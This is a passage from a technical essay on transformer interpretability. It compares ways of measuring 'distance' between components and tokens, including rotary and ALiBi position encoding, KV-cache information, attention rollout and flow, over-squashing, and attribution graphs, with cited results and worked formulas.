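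The comparison must use weights that include LayerNorm's learned scale, which can stretch individual axes before a component reads them. Wang includes this scale in every read matrix. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this kind of preprocessing substantially changes composition scores in GPT-2 small, so published scores are comparable only if researchers prepared the weights the same way.

More rewritings are possible at the end of the network, since no further normalisation follows the last LayerNorm. Let $\lambda$ be the final normalised vector and $\gamma$ the unembedding vector of a token, so that the token's score is $\lambda^\top\gamma$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

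$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top(A\gamma) = \lambda^\top\gamma$$

so stretching the space of final vectors changes no predictions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this freedom to place texts and tokens in a shared space, following the "causal inner product" of Park and colleagues (2024). An inner product is the rule that defines lengths and angles. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the purpose of this one is to give a single geometric account of reading a concept from a model's vectors and of changing the model's behaviour by adding to them.

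The same question arises for claims that models represent concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that these claims form a family and differ in which representations they treat as the same. Subspace overlap likewise has no definite value without a rule for which rewritings count as the same model. LayerNorm determines that rule for the residual stream, but researchers have to choose one for the final vectors.

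### Directions that many components read

So far each comparison has involved one writer and one reader, but some directions in the residual stream have many readers. A write to one of these directions is close to much of the network.

Wang looked for such directions by adding up how strongly every attention head and the embedding and unembedding matrices couple with each direction in the stream. Of the ten directions with the highest totals, he chose the two that carry the most information about token positions relative to token identities. Deleting those two directions at every layer removed 82% to 96% of the advantage on repeated text in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. In Pythia-6.9B, the two directions make up about 0.05% of the stream's 4,096 dimensions.

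The deletion also damaged the models in other ways. In GPT-2 small, the error on ordinary text rose by 1.6 nats, so the probability of the correct next token typically fell to about a fifth of its original value. In Pythia-6.9B, the error rose by 8.6 nats, enough to ruin nearly all of the model's predictions. The two directions are important, but at least in the Pythia models they are not specific to copying.

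Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied widely read directions in much larger models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the score of each vocabulary token, at the same position and at later ones. Averaging these effects over a thousand prompts gives one direction per token at each layer. Each direction roughly represents the model's readiness to use that word at some point.

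At any position, only about 25 of these directions are strongly active. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the set of vectors formed by adding positive multiples of a few of these directions. They report that J-space directions match the input weights of later components far more broadly than other directions do. Some of this is expected, because they found the directions by measuring effects that pass through those components.

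Their interventions are stronger evidence. They split the model's representation of a concept, such as a particular sport, into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and swapped in a different item by changing only one of the two parts. With changes of equal size, changing the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

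In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use that representation to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The J-space behaves this way only in a middle band of layers, from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, and it never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the residual stream. A representation's share of the stream is therefore a poor guide to how much of the network can use it.

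The J-space is also a difficult case for any measure of subspace overlap. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the J-space directions together may span the whole stream. If they do, the J-space as a subspace is the entire stream, and a reader that covers every dimension equally has a $C^2$ of exactly $1/d$, the chance level, with any writer. The J-space is distinctive because only a few of its directions are active at once, and subspace overlap ignores which ones are active. Researchers can still measure a component's overlap with each direction separately.

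A feature isn't necessarily a natural abstraction just because many parts of the network can read it. Gurnee and colleagues could put nearly arbitrary content into the J-space by prompting the model. When they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a crooked painting, "orange" became the strongest J-space reading across a range of layers. A prompt could presumably do the same with the result of a coin flip, so being close to many readers fails the fifth test.

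## Token position as distance

Token distance depends only on where in the text two components act, which subspace overlap does not measure. Anyone can count the tokens between two positions before choosing a feature to study, and rewriting the model's weights does not change the count. Token distance therefore passes the first and fourth tests.

A gap of the same number of tokens can weaken attention a great deal or not at all, depending on the position encoding, the part of the design that gives attention access to token order. The number of steps that information needs to cross the gap depends instead on which positions each layer can read.

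### How many layers a gap requires

With full attention, a head can read every earlier position, so any earlier token is one attention step away. Some models save memory and computing time by restricting heads to a sliding window of the latest $w$ positions, including the current one. A head at position $i$ then reads back only as far as position $i-(w-1)$. The vector there may already contain information that the layer below brought from another $w-1$ positions back. After $L$ layers, information can have travelled at most $L(w-1)$ positions, so the least number of layers that can bridge a gap of $g$ tokens is

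$$L_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{g}{w-1} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a window of 1,024 positions and a gap of 10,000 tokens, $10{,}000/1{,}023$ is about 9.8, so the information needs ten layers. A 12-layer model with this window cannot use anything more than 12,276 tokens back, unless the text in between repeats it.

Relaying information is also harder than reading it directly. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the induction head at position 8 finds "sat" by matching its query against the mark at position 2. With a window of four positions, it can attend back only to "mat" at position 5. A head at "mat" would have to copy both "sat" and its mark before the second "cat" shows that they are needed. With full attention, the head at position 8 selects the information after that "cat" has appeared.

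One full-attention layer is enough to remove the dependence on the gap. In a model that mixes the two types, information stays at its own position until the next full-attention layer, which moves it across any gap in one step.

### Two ways to encode position

GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding, which gives its heads no built-in preference for nearby tokens. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, proposed a method called ALiBi that builds in such a preference. It drops the position vectors and subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance:

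$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(i-j)\right), \qquad j \le i$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $m$ is a slope that differs between heads. In a layer with eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. Before the softmax normalizes the weights, the penalty multiplies the weight of a token $g$ positions back by $e^{-mg}$.

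ALiBi comes closest to building a distance into the model. It subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the number of positions between the query and the key. But Press and colleagues chose the slopes that scale this penalty, after trying about ten sets by hand, and learned slopes did not work well on texts longer than those in training. A strong enough match between query and key can also outweigh any penalty.

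Rotary encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*, is now much more common. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $i$, it rotates the $r$-th arrow by the angle $i\theta_r$. The match between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ then depends on position only through the difference:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{r=0}^{d/2-1} |q_r|\,|k_r| \cos\big((i-j)\,\theta_r + \varphi_r\big), \qquad \theta_r = 10000^{-2r/d}$$

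In this formula, $|q_r|$ and $|k_r|$ are the lengths of the two arrows, and $\varphi_r$ is the angle between them before rotation. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and completes a circle in just over six tokens. The slowest turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token and takes roughly 60,000 tokens to complete a circle.

The table below, calculated from these formulas, shows how much of a query-key match remains at three distances. The ALiBi columns give the factor that multiplies the attention weight before normalisation. The rotary columns give the factor that multiplies the score when the query and key point in the same direction before rotation.

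| Tokens apart | ALiBi, slope 1/2 | ALiBi, slope 1/256 | Rotary, fastest pair | Rotary, slowest pair | Rotary, average of many pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 127 | below $10^{-27}$ | 0.61 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.995 | 0.19 |

The gap is six tokens in the cat sentence and 127 in Wang's test. A gap of 127 tokens leaves almost no attention in one ALiBi head but reduces it by less than half in another head in the same layer. In a rotary embedding, the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions gives a better match between query and key at 1,000 tokens than at 127.

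### Whether rotary encoding makes attention decay

Su and colleagues state that the score decays as two tokens move apart, and they count this as an advantage of their method, but they prove only an upper limit on the score's size. This limit is the product of two factors, one depending on the query and key and the other only on the distance. The second factor falls over the roughly 250 tokens they plot.

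A score well below the limit need not fall when the limit does. For example, a single pair that turns one radian per token, with $\varphi = -3$ and arrows of length 1, has a score of −0.99 at distance 0, 1 at distance 3 and −0.99 at distance 6.

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues prove that for any non-zero query and any distance, some key receives the most attention when it is exactly that far from the query. They also show that if queries and keys are independent random vectors from a normal distribution, the expected attention score is zero at every distance. Rotating such a key does not change its distribution, so the typical size of the score does not fall with distance.

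A trained head learns queries and keys that match, so independent random vectors are not a realistic model of it. *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) instead assumes that query and key are positively aligned, to the same degree in every coordinate pair. The expected score then falls roughly with the logarithm of the distance. At a gap of $g$ tokens, pairs for which $g\theta_r$ is well below 1 have hardly turned, while faster pairs have turned so far that their contributions largely cancel. Because the speeds are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in the gap lowers the expected score by about a quarter of its original value, as the last column of the table shows.

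Rotary encoding therefore produces decay under one assumption about queries and keys but not under another. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) likewise concludes that, for a given query, key and head, a greater distance does not imply a lower score. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) nevertheless argues from the upper limit that attention must decay, and uses this to explain why models that read images attend less to the image as their answer grows longer. The upper limit cannot establish that effect, though it may be real.

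### What trained heads do with distance

Barbero and colleagues measured the average lengths of the arrows in Gemma 7B's queries and keys to see how the model uses the different speeds. The slow pairs had by far the longest arrows, so they can affect the score most. In a head that relies on them, the score barely changes with distance over a few thousand tokens.

A few heads do the opposite, such as one in Gemma's first layer that uses the fast pairs to attend to the preceding token whatever the words are. The previous-token head in the induction circuit also attends to the preceding token. Barbero and colleagues show that a head can do this if all keys are the same and the query is that key rotated by one token's worth, so that it lines up with the key one position back and with no other. They prove that a head without any position encoding cannot produce this pattern, because it gives repeated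 tokens the same score.

Over long texts, even the slow pairs rotate far enough to disrupt a match. Barbero and colleagues therefore trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models in which the slowest quarter of the pairs did not rotate. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia text and barely changed on a second dataset. The gain is small, and the texts had at most about 8,000 tokens, but the result suggests that these models did not need the slow rotation.

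*CoPE* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis for long contexts. It shows mathematically that a head's preference for similar tokens over random ones shrinks with distance, mainly because of the slow pairs, and it reduces the problem by damping them. The ordinary pattern can also break down on texts longer than those in training, as Shen, Yin and colleagues report in *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?* They suspect the cause is a high proportion of obtuse angles between queries and keys. That would fit the formula, since an obtuse angle has a negative cosine, which rotation can raise.

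*HoPE* (2024) compares several position encodings and finds that trained models' attention declines with distance only locally. Over the whole context, attention forms a U shape, high for the most recent and the earliest tokens and lower in between. Measured by attention, a token in the middle of a long text can therefore be farther away than the first one. Some of the bias towards early tokens may come from the way attention paths combine over many layers.

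The pattern also varies with depth. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) measured the similarity between vectors at different positions in 14 models answering multiple-choice questions. The share of this similarity between positions at most four tokens apart rises to a peak, then falls in later layers as more of the similarity is between positions further apart. His measure is symmetric, so it cannot show which position influenced which.

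Some designers now treat dependence on distance as a fault. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) calls distance a poor proxy for relevance, because a model that favours nearby tokens may neglect evidence further back. Its alternative keeps the fast rotations but replaces position in the slow pairs with a coordinate that the model computes from the tokens' content. The paper compares six encodings and reports that this one was more resistant to recency effects and to interference during retrieval. In such a model, two positions 500 tokens apart can be near or far depending on the text.

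### Why the past does not fade in a full-attention model

A Telephone argument requires a Markov chain, regardless of how much weight a head gives to distant tokens. The vectors at successive positions do not form one, because attention can move information from position 2 to position 8 without passing it through the positions in between.

Later positions read the keys and values that earlier positions computed. When a model generates text, it stores these in a cache to avoid recomputing them. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) identify this cache, together with the current token, as the state through which a transformer's past affects its future predictions. This state is therefore the Markov blanket between earlier and later positions.

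Let $K_t$ be the cache after $t$ tokens. The next cache $K_{t+1}$ consists of $K_t$ and the new keys and values from position $t+1$. For any earlier point $s$, all of $K_s$ is still present in $K_t$, so

$$I(K_s; K_t) = H(K_s) \qquad \text{for every } t \ge s$$

The caches form a Markov chain only because each one contains all its predecessors. No information is lost from one cache to the next, so the chain fails the third test. This preservation of information follows directly from how attention works, whereas in the chain of layers it followed from a theorem about trained weights.

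### Models with a fixed-size memory

Recurrent networks and state-space models work differently. They read a text one token at a time and keep a hidden state $h_t$ of fixed size, which each new token updates:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

A state of 10,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold at most 160,000 bits. A random token from GPT-2's vocabulary carries about 15.6 bits, so after about 10,000 random tokens the state must start to lose information. Ordinary text is more predictable, so it would fill the state more slowly.

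The same is true of a transformer in which every layer uses a sliding window, because each layer needs only the keys and values of the last $w-1$ positions. But if a hybrid combines state-space layers with even one full-attention layer, that layer's cache still grows with the text, so the blanket contains keys and values for every position even if the state-space layers have lost information about earlier ones.

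A fixed-size state is a bottleneck, but the sequence of states is not always a Markov chain. If a person wrote the text, the next token can bring back information that the state has lost. For example, a novel may name a character in chapter one and again in chapter ten, and the second mention gives the model information about chapter one that did not pass through its state. When the model generates the text itself, it samples each token using only the current state and the latest token. The state and latest token together then form a Markov chain, so their information about the opening of the text cannot increase.

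*Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (Lin and Tegmark, 2016) shows what happens to that information in the long run. The result covers chains with a finite number of possible states, which includes any model running on a computer with finite memory. If every state can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not cycle, information about the start decays exponentially towards zero. Otherwise some of it can last forever. The Telephone theorem allows the same two outcomes, but this result also shows what can survive, namely which group of states the model has entered and cannot leave. A single bit that nothing overwrites is enough to create two such groups. A coin flip stored in that bit would survive, so the construction passes the third test but still fails the fifth.

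Chen and colleagues proved that the information a model can capture between the first and second halves of a text is at most proportional to the size of its state, plus a constant. They then compared GPT-2 models with Mamba, a family of state-space models, on books published before 1919, in stretches of 4,096 tokens. GPT-2 with 125 million weights and Mamba with 130 million predicted about equally well early in a stretch, but GPT-2 did better towards the end. A 355-million-weight GPT-2 predicted less well than a 790-million-weight Mamba at early positions but matched it at later ones.

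These results come from small, older models, and Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that Mamba is the inferior design. Mamba's compute grows more slowly with sequence length, so a larger Mamba can still need less compute to run than a smaller transformer. The comparison does show that a bottleneck between positions measurably affects prediction, which is some evidence that the fixed-size state discards useful information.

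### How much distant stretches of text have in common

Even if a model retains its entire context, the text may contain less information about what came before as the distance grows. Lin and Tegmark measured the mutual information between two characters as a function of the number of characters between them. In English and French text, it fell roughly as a power of the distance. In the Markov chain they plot for comparison, it falls as $e^{-g/6}$, where $g$ is the distance in characters. Going from 10 to 100 characters therefore divides the mutual information by more than three million in the Markov chain, but by only about three under a power law with exponent 1/2.

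A toy grammar shows how the information shared by two characters can decay slowly with distance. A single symbol produces several new ones, each of which produces several more, until the text is complete. Two characters far apart in the text may share an ancestor only a few generations back, because the number of generations grows with the logarithm of the gap. If each symbol produces two others, characters about 1,000 positions apart typically share an ancestor about ten generations back. Information falls exponentially with the number of generations, so it falls as a power of the distance in the text. In this grammar, the number of generations back to a shared ancestor is a better measure of distance than the number of characters between two positions.

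Measurements from real text are less clear. Lin and Tegmark note that poems seem to account for much of the long-range information in their French sample, and web formatting for much of it in Wikipedia. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) disputes the power law and reports exponential decay over the first ten characters, followed by a near-plateau. Chen and colleagues measured distance in tokens instead of characters and found a power law in both books and Wikipedia after correcting for a bias in the estimate. Without the correction, their curve also levelled off at long distances, so the same bias may partly explain the earlier plateau. Their Wikipedia measurements stop at 256 tokens.

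No Markov chain over the characters themselves, of any order, can produce a power law. *Predictability, complexity and learning* notes in a footnote that Cover and King used this in 1978 to criticise reports of power laws in text, but adds that language may not be a Markov process.

The information shared by pairs of characters or tokens also does not determine how much longer stretches share. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a text in which every token is the same. Any two tokens share as much information as possible, whatever the distance between them, but two long halves share no more than two single tokens do, because the only thing to learn is which token repeats. They also construct two families of distributions in which the information between pairs decays in the same way but the information between halves differs greatly.

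Chen and colleagues estimated the information shared between adjacent halves of real text by comparing how well Llama 3.1 405B predicted the second half with and without the first. The shared information grew as a power of the total length over thousands of tokens. When they split the text unevenly, the exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, so doubling the length increased the shared information by roughly 50% to 75%. These estimates depend on how well the model approximates real text, and Chen and colleagues think they probably underestimated the growth.

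Chen and colleagues measured adjacent halves, however, not stretches separated by other text. Basic inequalities still imply that two separated stretches share at least as much information as any one token from the first shares with any one token from the second, and at most as much as everything before the gap shares with everything after it. How fast the shared information falls between those limits as the gap widens is an open empirical question.

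### Whether the network mirrors the text

Correlations between tokens decline with distance in the training data, but a network trained on that data need not reproduce the decline. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) compares the Pile, the collection on which Pythia was trained, with texts that a Pythia model generated at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At one critical temperature, a statistic based on proper nouns shows long-range correlations similar to those in the Pile. The same weights can thus produce text with different long-range correlations, depending on the temperature chosen after training.

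A match in the output would not show that the model's internal states lose information at the same rate. In a full-attention model they cannot, since the cache keeps the opening of the text whether or not anything later depends on it. But the opening becomes less useful for predicting text as the distance from it grows. Anyone making a natural-abstraction argument based on token position would therefore have to rely on the loss of information in the text, for instance by treating separate segments as the parts, and then check whether the model represents what those segments share.

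## Paths through attention as distance

A single graph can represent both token position and layer depth, whereas a count of tokens or layers captures only one. The graph has a node for the residual-stream vector at each position and layer, and an arrow from each node to every node in the next layer that can receive information from it. With full attention, those are the nodes at the same position and at all later ones. An attention path is a route along these arrows.

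### How many paths connect two tokens

Suppose a path crosses $L$ layers and ends $g$ tokens after it starts. In each layer it moves forward by some number of tokens, possibly zero, and the moves must add up to $g$. The number of ways to do this is

$$\binom{g+L-1}{L-1}$$

In a 12-layer model such as GPT-2 small, 12 paths lead from a token to the next position, and 352,716 lead to the position ten tokens later. For the 127-token gap in Wang's test, there are about $5.8 \times 10^{15}$. The number of paths grows with the gap because each token in between is another place to stop on the way. If more paths between two positions make them closer, then positions farther apart in the text are closer by this measure.

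Only 12 of the 352,716 paths cover the ten tokens in a single attention step, one for each layer in which the jump could happen. Like the layer count, the path count rises when someone inserts a layer that writes nothing. A thirteenth layer would raise it to 646,646.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Most of these paths contribute very little. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to weight them. The first, attention rollout, takes three steps.

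1. For each layer, average the attention weights over all heads. The result is a matrix $A$ that records how much position $i$ attends to position $j$.
2. Replace $A$ with $\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 I$, where the identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection.
3. Multiply the matrices of all the layers together.

The multiplication gives each path the product of its weights and adds up all paths between the same two endpoints.

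The second method, attention flow, treats attention weights as pipe capacities. For each input token, it finds the largest amount that could flow between that token and a given vector in a higher layer. The narrowest pipe limits each path, and paths that share a pipe must share its capacity.

Take three tokens and suppose that every position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. The third position gives each token a weight of 1/3, the second gives 1/2 to each of the first two, and the first attends only to itself. Without the skip connection, the share that the third position draws from the first token after two layers is

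$$\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 \approx 0.61$$

The three terms are the paths through the first, second and third positions in the middle layer. The table applies the same rules to other cases:

| Calculation for the third position | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, 2 layers, no skip connection | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Rollout, 2 layers, half skip connection | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
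| Flow, 2 layers, half skip connection | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Rollout, 3 layers, half skip connection | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Rollout, 12 layers, half skip connection | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Rollout, 12 layers, 95% skip connection | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

Flow values don't add up to one because the algorithm finds each token's maximum flow separately. Which token is nearest depends on whether the skip connection is included and how much weight it receives. The third row from the bottom also shows what rollout would give if an empty layer with the same attention pattern were inserted into the two-layer model. That layer writes nothing to the residual stream, but rollout still treats it as mixing the tokens.

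Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer they trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They blanked out each input token in turn and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. At the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, but only 0.29 for raw attention weights. On a pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences, all three methods did poorly, correlating at most 0.14 with a gradient-based measure of importance. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that the original tests never compared the scores with relevance labels independent of the network.

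Abnar and Zuidema's transformer had no causal mask. They warn that in models with one, both methods are biased toward the first tokens, because every later position can attend to them.

### Bias towards the first tokens

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in networks with attention but no skip connections or MLPs, the cumulative attention weight on the first token tends to 1 as the number of layers grows without limit, regardless of the text. The theorem assumes that the query and key matrices stay below a fixed size and that products of the value matrices remain bounded. Softmax never assigns a weight of exactly zero, so each layer shifts some weight to earlier positions, and the causal mask prevents any of it from moving back to later ones.

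The shift is fast when attention is uniform. For this case, Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the density of influence at relative position $x$ in a long text, where 0 is the beginning and 1 the end:

$$\rho_L(x) = \frac{1}{(L-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{L-1}$$

By this formula, one layer spreads the weight evenly over the text, two layers put a third of it on the first tenth, and twelve layers put more than 99.99% there.

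A model whose layers each favor nearby tokens doesn't necessarily favor them overall. Wu and colleagues find that under ALiBi's distance penalty with slope $m$, the cumulative weight of a token $g$ positions back is, up to constant factors, the path count times $e^{-mg}$. In a model with $L$ layers, this product peaks near $g = (L-1)/(e^m-1)$. For 12 layers, the peak is about 17 tokens back with a slope of 1/2 and about 2,800 tokens back with a slope of 1/256.

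Real language models don't collapse onto the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the difference to the skip connection, whose strength they measure instead of setting it to one half. If $X_{t-1}$ and $X_t$ are the residual-stream vectors before and after attention in layer $t$, and $U_t$ is what attention added, the weight of the attention branch is

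$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert X_t\rVert + \lVert U_t\rVert - \lVert X_{t-1}\rVert}{2\lVert X_t\rVert}$$

This weight is zero for a layer that writes nothing, so such a layer no longer affects the result. They prove that, under assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues, the first token takes over in an infinitely deep network if and only if the $\lambda_t$ add up to infinity. Any fixed mixing weight, including one half, therefore still leads to collapse onto the first token.

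They compared the predicted profiles with measured ones in ten models of 3 to 176 billion weights, using three collections of text. They measured a token's influence by how much a small change to its embedding would alter the probability of the predicted next token. The error was how far influence would have to move, as a share of the text's length, to turn one profile into the other. It averaged 0.62 without skip connections, 0.60 with their strength fixed at one half, and 0.09 with their measured strengths. On a 256-token text, 0.09 is about 23 tokens. Rollout can therefore describe average influence quite well, but only with measured skip-connection strengths.

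Many of the measured profiles are U-shaped, resembling the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long text. Chowdhury found a U-shape in GPT-2 and a 24-layer Qwen2 model before training. In Qwen2, the shape was almost the same with and without rotary encoding. However, the skip connection in his formula favours only the last token, so it cannot explain a preference for the last few tokens.

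Training evidently matters too. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer attention networks to find the label of a matching item in a list of eight. Accuracy was U-shaped only when the training data favoured the first and last positions. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) combines the two influences in a theory where training changes the sensitivity to each position and the skip connection separately favours recent tokens. I think this account is more plausible, but it still concerns sensitivity rather than retrieval. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between their profiles and actual retrieval failures to future work.

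### Over-squashing

Paths can also limit how much one token affects another. Researchers who study graph neural networks, which pass messages between connected nodes, call this over-squashing. It occurs when information from many nodes must pass through a bottleneck. Researchers often measure it by how much a small change at one node alters another.

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to language models. They prove that the sensitivity of the last token's final vector to an input token is at most a constant times the sum of the weighted paths between them. To simplify the proof, they replace each normalisation step with a constant and assume that attention weights don't depend on the input. An early token has many paths to the final vector, while the last token has only one, which stays at the same position in every layer.

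The bound is an upper limit, so many paths make high sensitivity possible but don't guarantee it. The paper's tests on Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, fit the expected pattern. The model had to report either the first digit of a string such as 0111 or the last digit of a string such as 1110. It did better on the first digit. When asked for the last digit, it began to answer "one" instead of "zero" at about 300 digits. A hint to check carefully helped considerably, so the information was still available to some extent.

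Barbero and colleagues also prove that if two texts are identical except that one repeats the final token once more, their last-token vectors become arbitrarily close as the texts get longer, provided the effect of position encoding fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the gap was near the limit of numerical precision after about 50 repeated digits, but adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. These results are compatible with the proof that different texts have different vectors, because that proof sets no minimum gap. They show that the absence of 16-bit collisions among 100,000 ordinary texts doesn't extend to highly repetitive ones.

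### What attention weights leave out

An attention weight gives the share of a token's value vector that a head copies, but not the vector's length or direction. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.01 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 1. Two heads may also copy opposite vectors that cancel. Rollout counts both cases as strong connections, and it leaves out the MLPs, which change what a vector contains between attention steps.

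Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use the vectors themselves. After each attention or MLP step, the new vector $y$ is a sum of contributions $z_1, \dots, z_m$, one of which is the old vector carried over by the skip connection. Each contribution receives the score

$$\max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_k - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of a vector's absolute entries. Dividing by the total of all scores gives its importance. Starting from the final vector, the algorithm works downwards and keeps only the connections above a threshold, such as 0.03. For a batch of 50 prompts on GPT-2 small this took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for a method that repeatedly replaces activations and reruns the model.

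The formula can still miss contributions that partly cancel others. If two contributions along the same axis are 3 and −1, their sum is 2, and the −1 scores zero even though it removed a third of the other. The graph can therefore omit erasures like those between adjacent layers.

The scores also depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the contributions are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with importances 0.75 and 0.25. Rotating the residual stream by 45 degrees changes the importances to 1 and 0, so the algorithm drops the second contribution even though the rotated model computes the same function. Ferrando and Voita do not discuss this case, but it follows from measuring length by the sum of absolute entries. Euclidean length, which rotation preserves, would avoid the problem.

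### Attribution graphs

Routes between whole vectors don't identify which information travels along them. Attribution graphs address this by using features as nodes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how researchers at Anthropic build them:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs using features of which only about a hundred are active at each token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
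2. For one prompt, they run the original model and keep its attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at the values they had. They also add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP.
3. Each feature's input is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The arrow from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all routes between them through skip connections and attention heads.
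4. They remove the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output.

The graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two main routes. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote any sport, and the other from "Michael Jordan" to features related to basketball.

The share of a model's behaviour that such graphs explain depends on the measure. Ameisen and colleagues ran an 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs and without error nodes. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Adding error nodes makes the outputs match exactly, because those nodes supply whatever the features miss, but the graph doesn't explain where the errors come from. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour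 by 20%.

Two models can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, so Ameisen and colleagues also changed features in the original model. For "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 95. When they reversed the features for the 6 in 36, it answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. When they reversed the features for the 9 in 59, it answered 91, although by the same logic the answer should have been 92. The results broadly agreed with the graphs but not in every detail.

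The most serious gap for this question is that the method fixes the attention weights, so the graph shows what a head copies but not why it attended there. In the induction circuit, an attribution graph can show "sat" being copied from position 2 to position 8, but it has no arrow for the previous-token mark, because that mark acts only through the later head's keys. Rollout multiplies the two attention steps in this circuit and so wrongly counts the first "cat" as a source of content for position 8.

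Two papers from 2026 extend attribution graphs to other kinds of model. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, human experts derive the final circuit from the graph. *DifFRACT* applies attribution graphs to transformers that generate images and tests how well they predict the effect of removing single nodes. The median rank correlations for three models were between 0.57 and 0.69, so the graphs help identify which nodes matter more but are far from exact.

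### Whether path strength works as a distance

A distance based on these weights can use either the strongest path between two tokens or the total weight of all paths between them. Suppose one token reaches a reader by a single path of weight 0.2, and another by ten paths of weight 0.05 each. The first token is closer by strongest path, but the second is closer by total weight, with 0.5 against 0.2. As with subspace overlap, taking minus the logarithm of either quantity gives only a one-way distance. Weights in attribution graphs can also be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Taking absolute values would make two paths that cancel look like a strong connection.

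Commute time, a symmetric alternative used in graph research, is the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one node to another and back. Barbero and colleagues note that more squashing occurs between nodes with a long commute time. In the graph of layers and positions, however, a walk that follows the arrows can never return, so commute time is infinite unless the arrows are treated as two-way.

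The strongest paths also change with the prompt. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) studied models that answer questions about a short text. In Pythia-2.8B, some heads helped name the city in a story only if it was a particular city, such as Cusco. A distance measured along individual heads would therefore change with the name of the city, even though the task is the same.

Whole layers behaved more consistently. When Variengien and Winsor copied the last position's vector in a middle layer from one prompt to another, the model answered the first prompt's question using the second prompt's story. This happened in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, so the stability of a path depends on how finely one divides the network.

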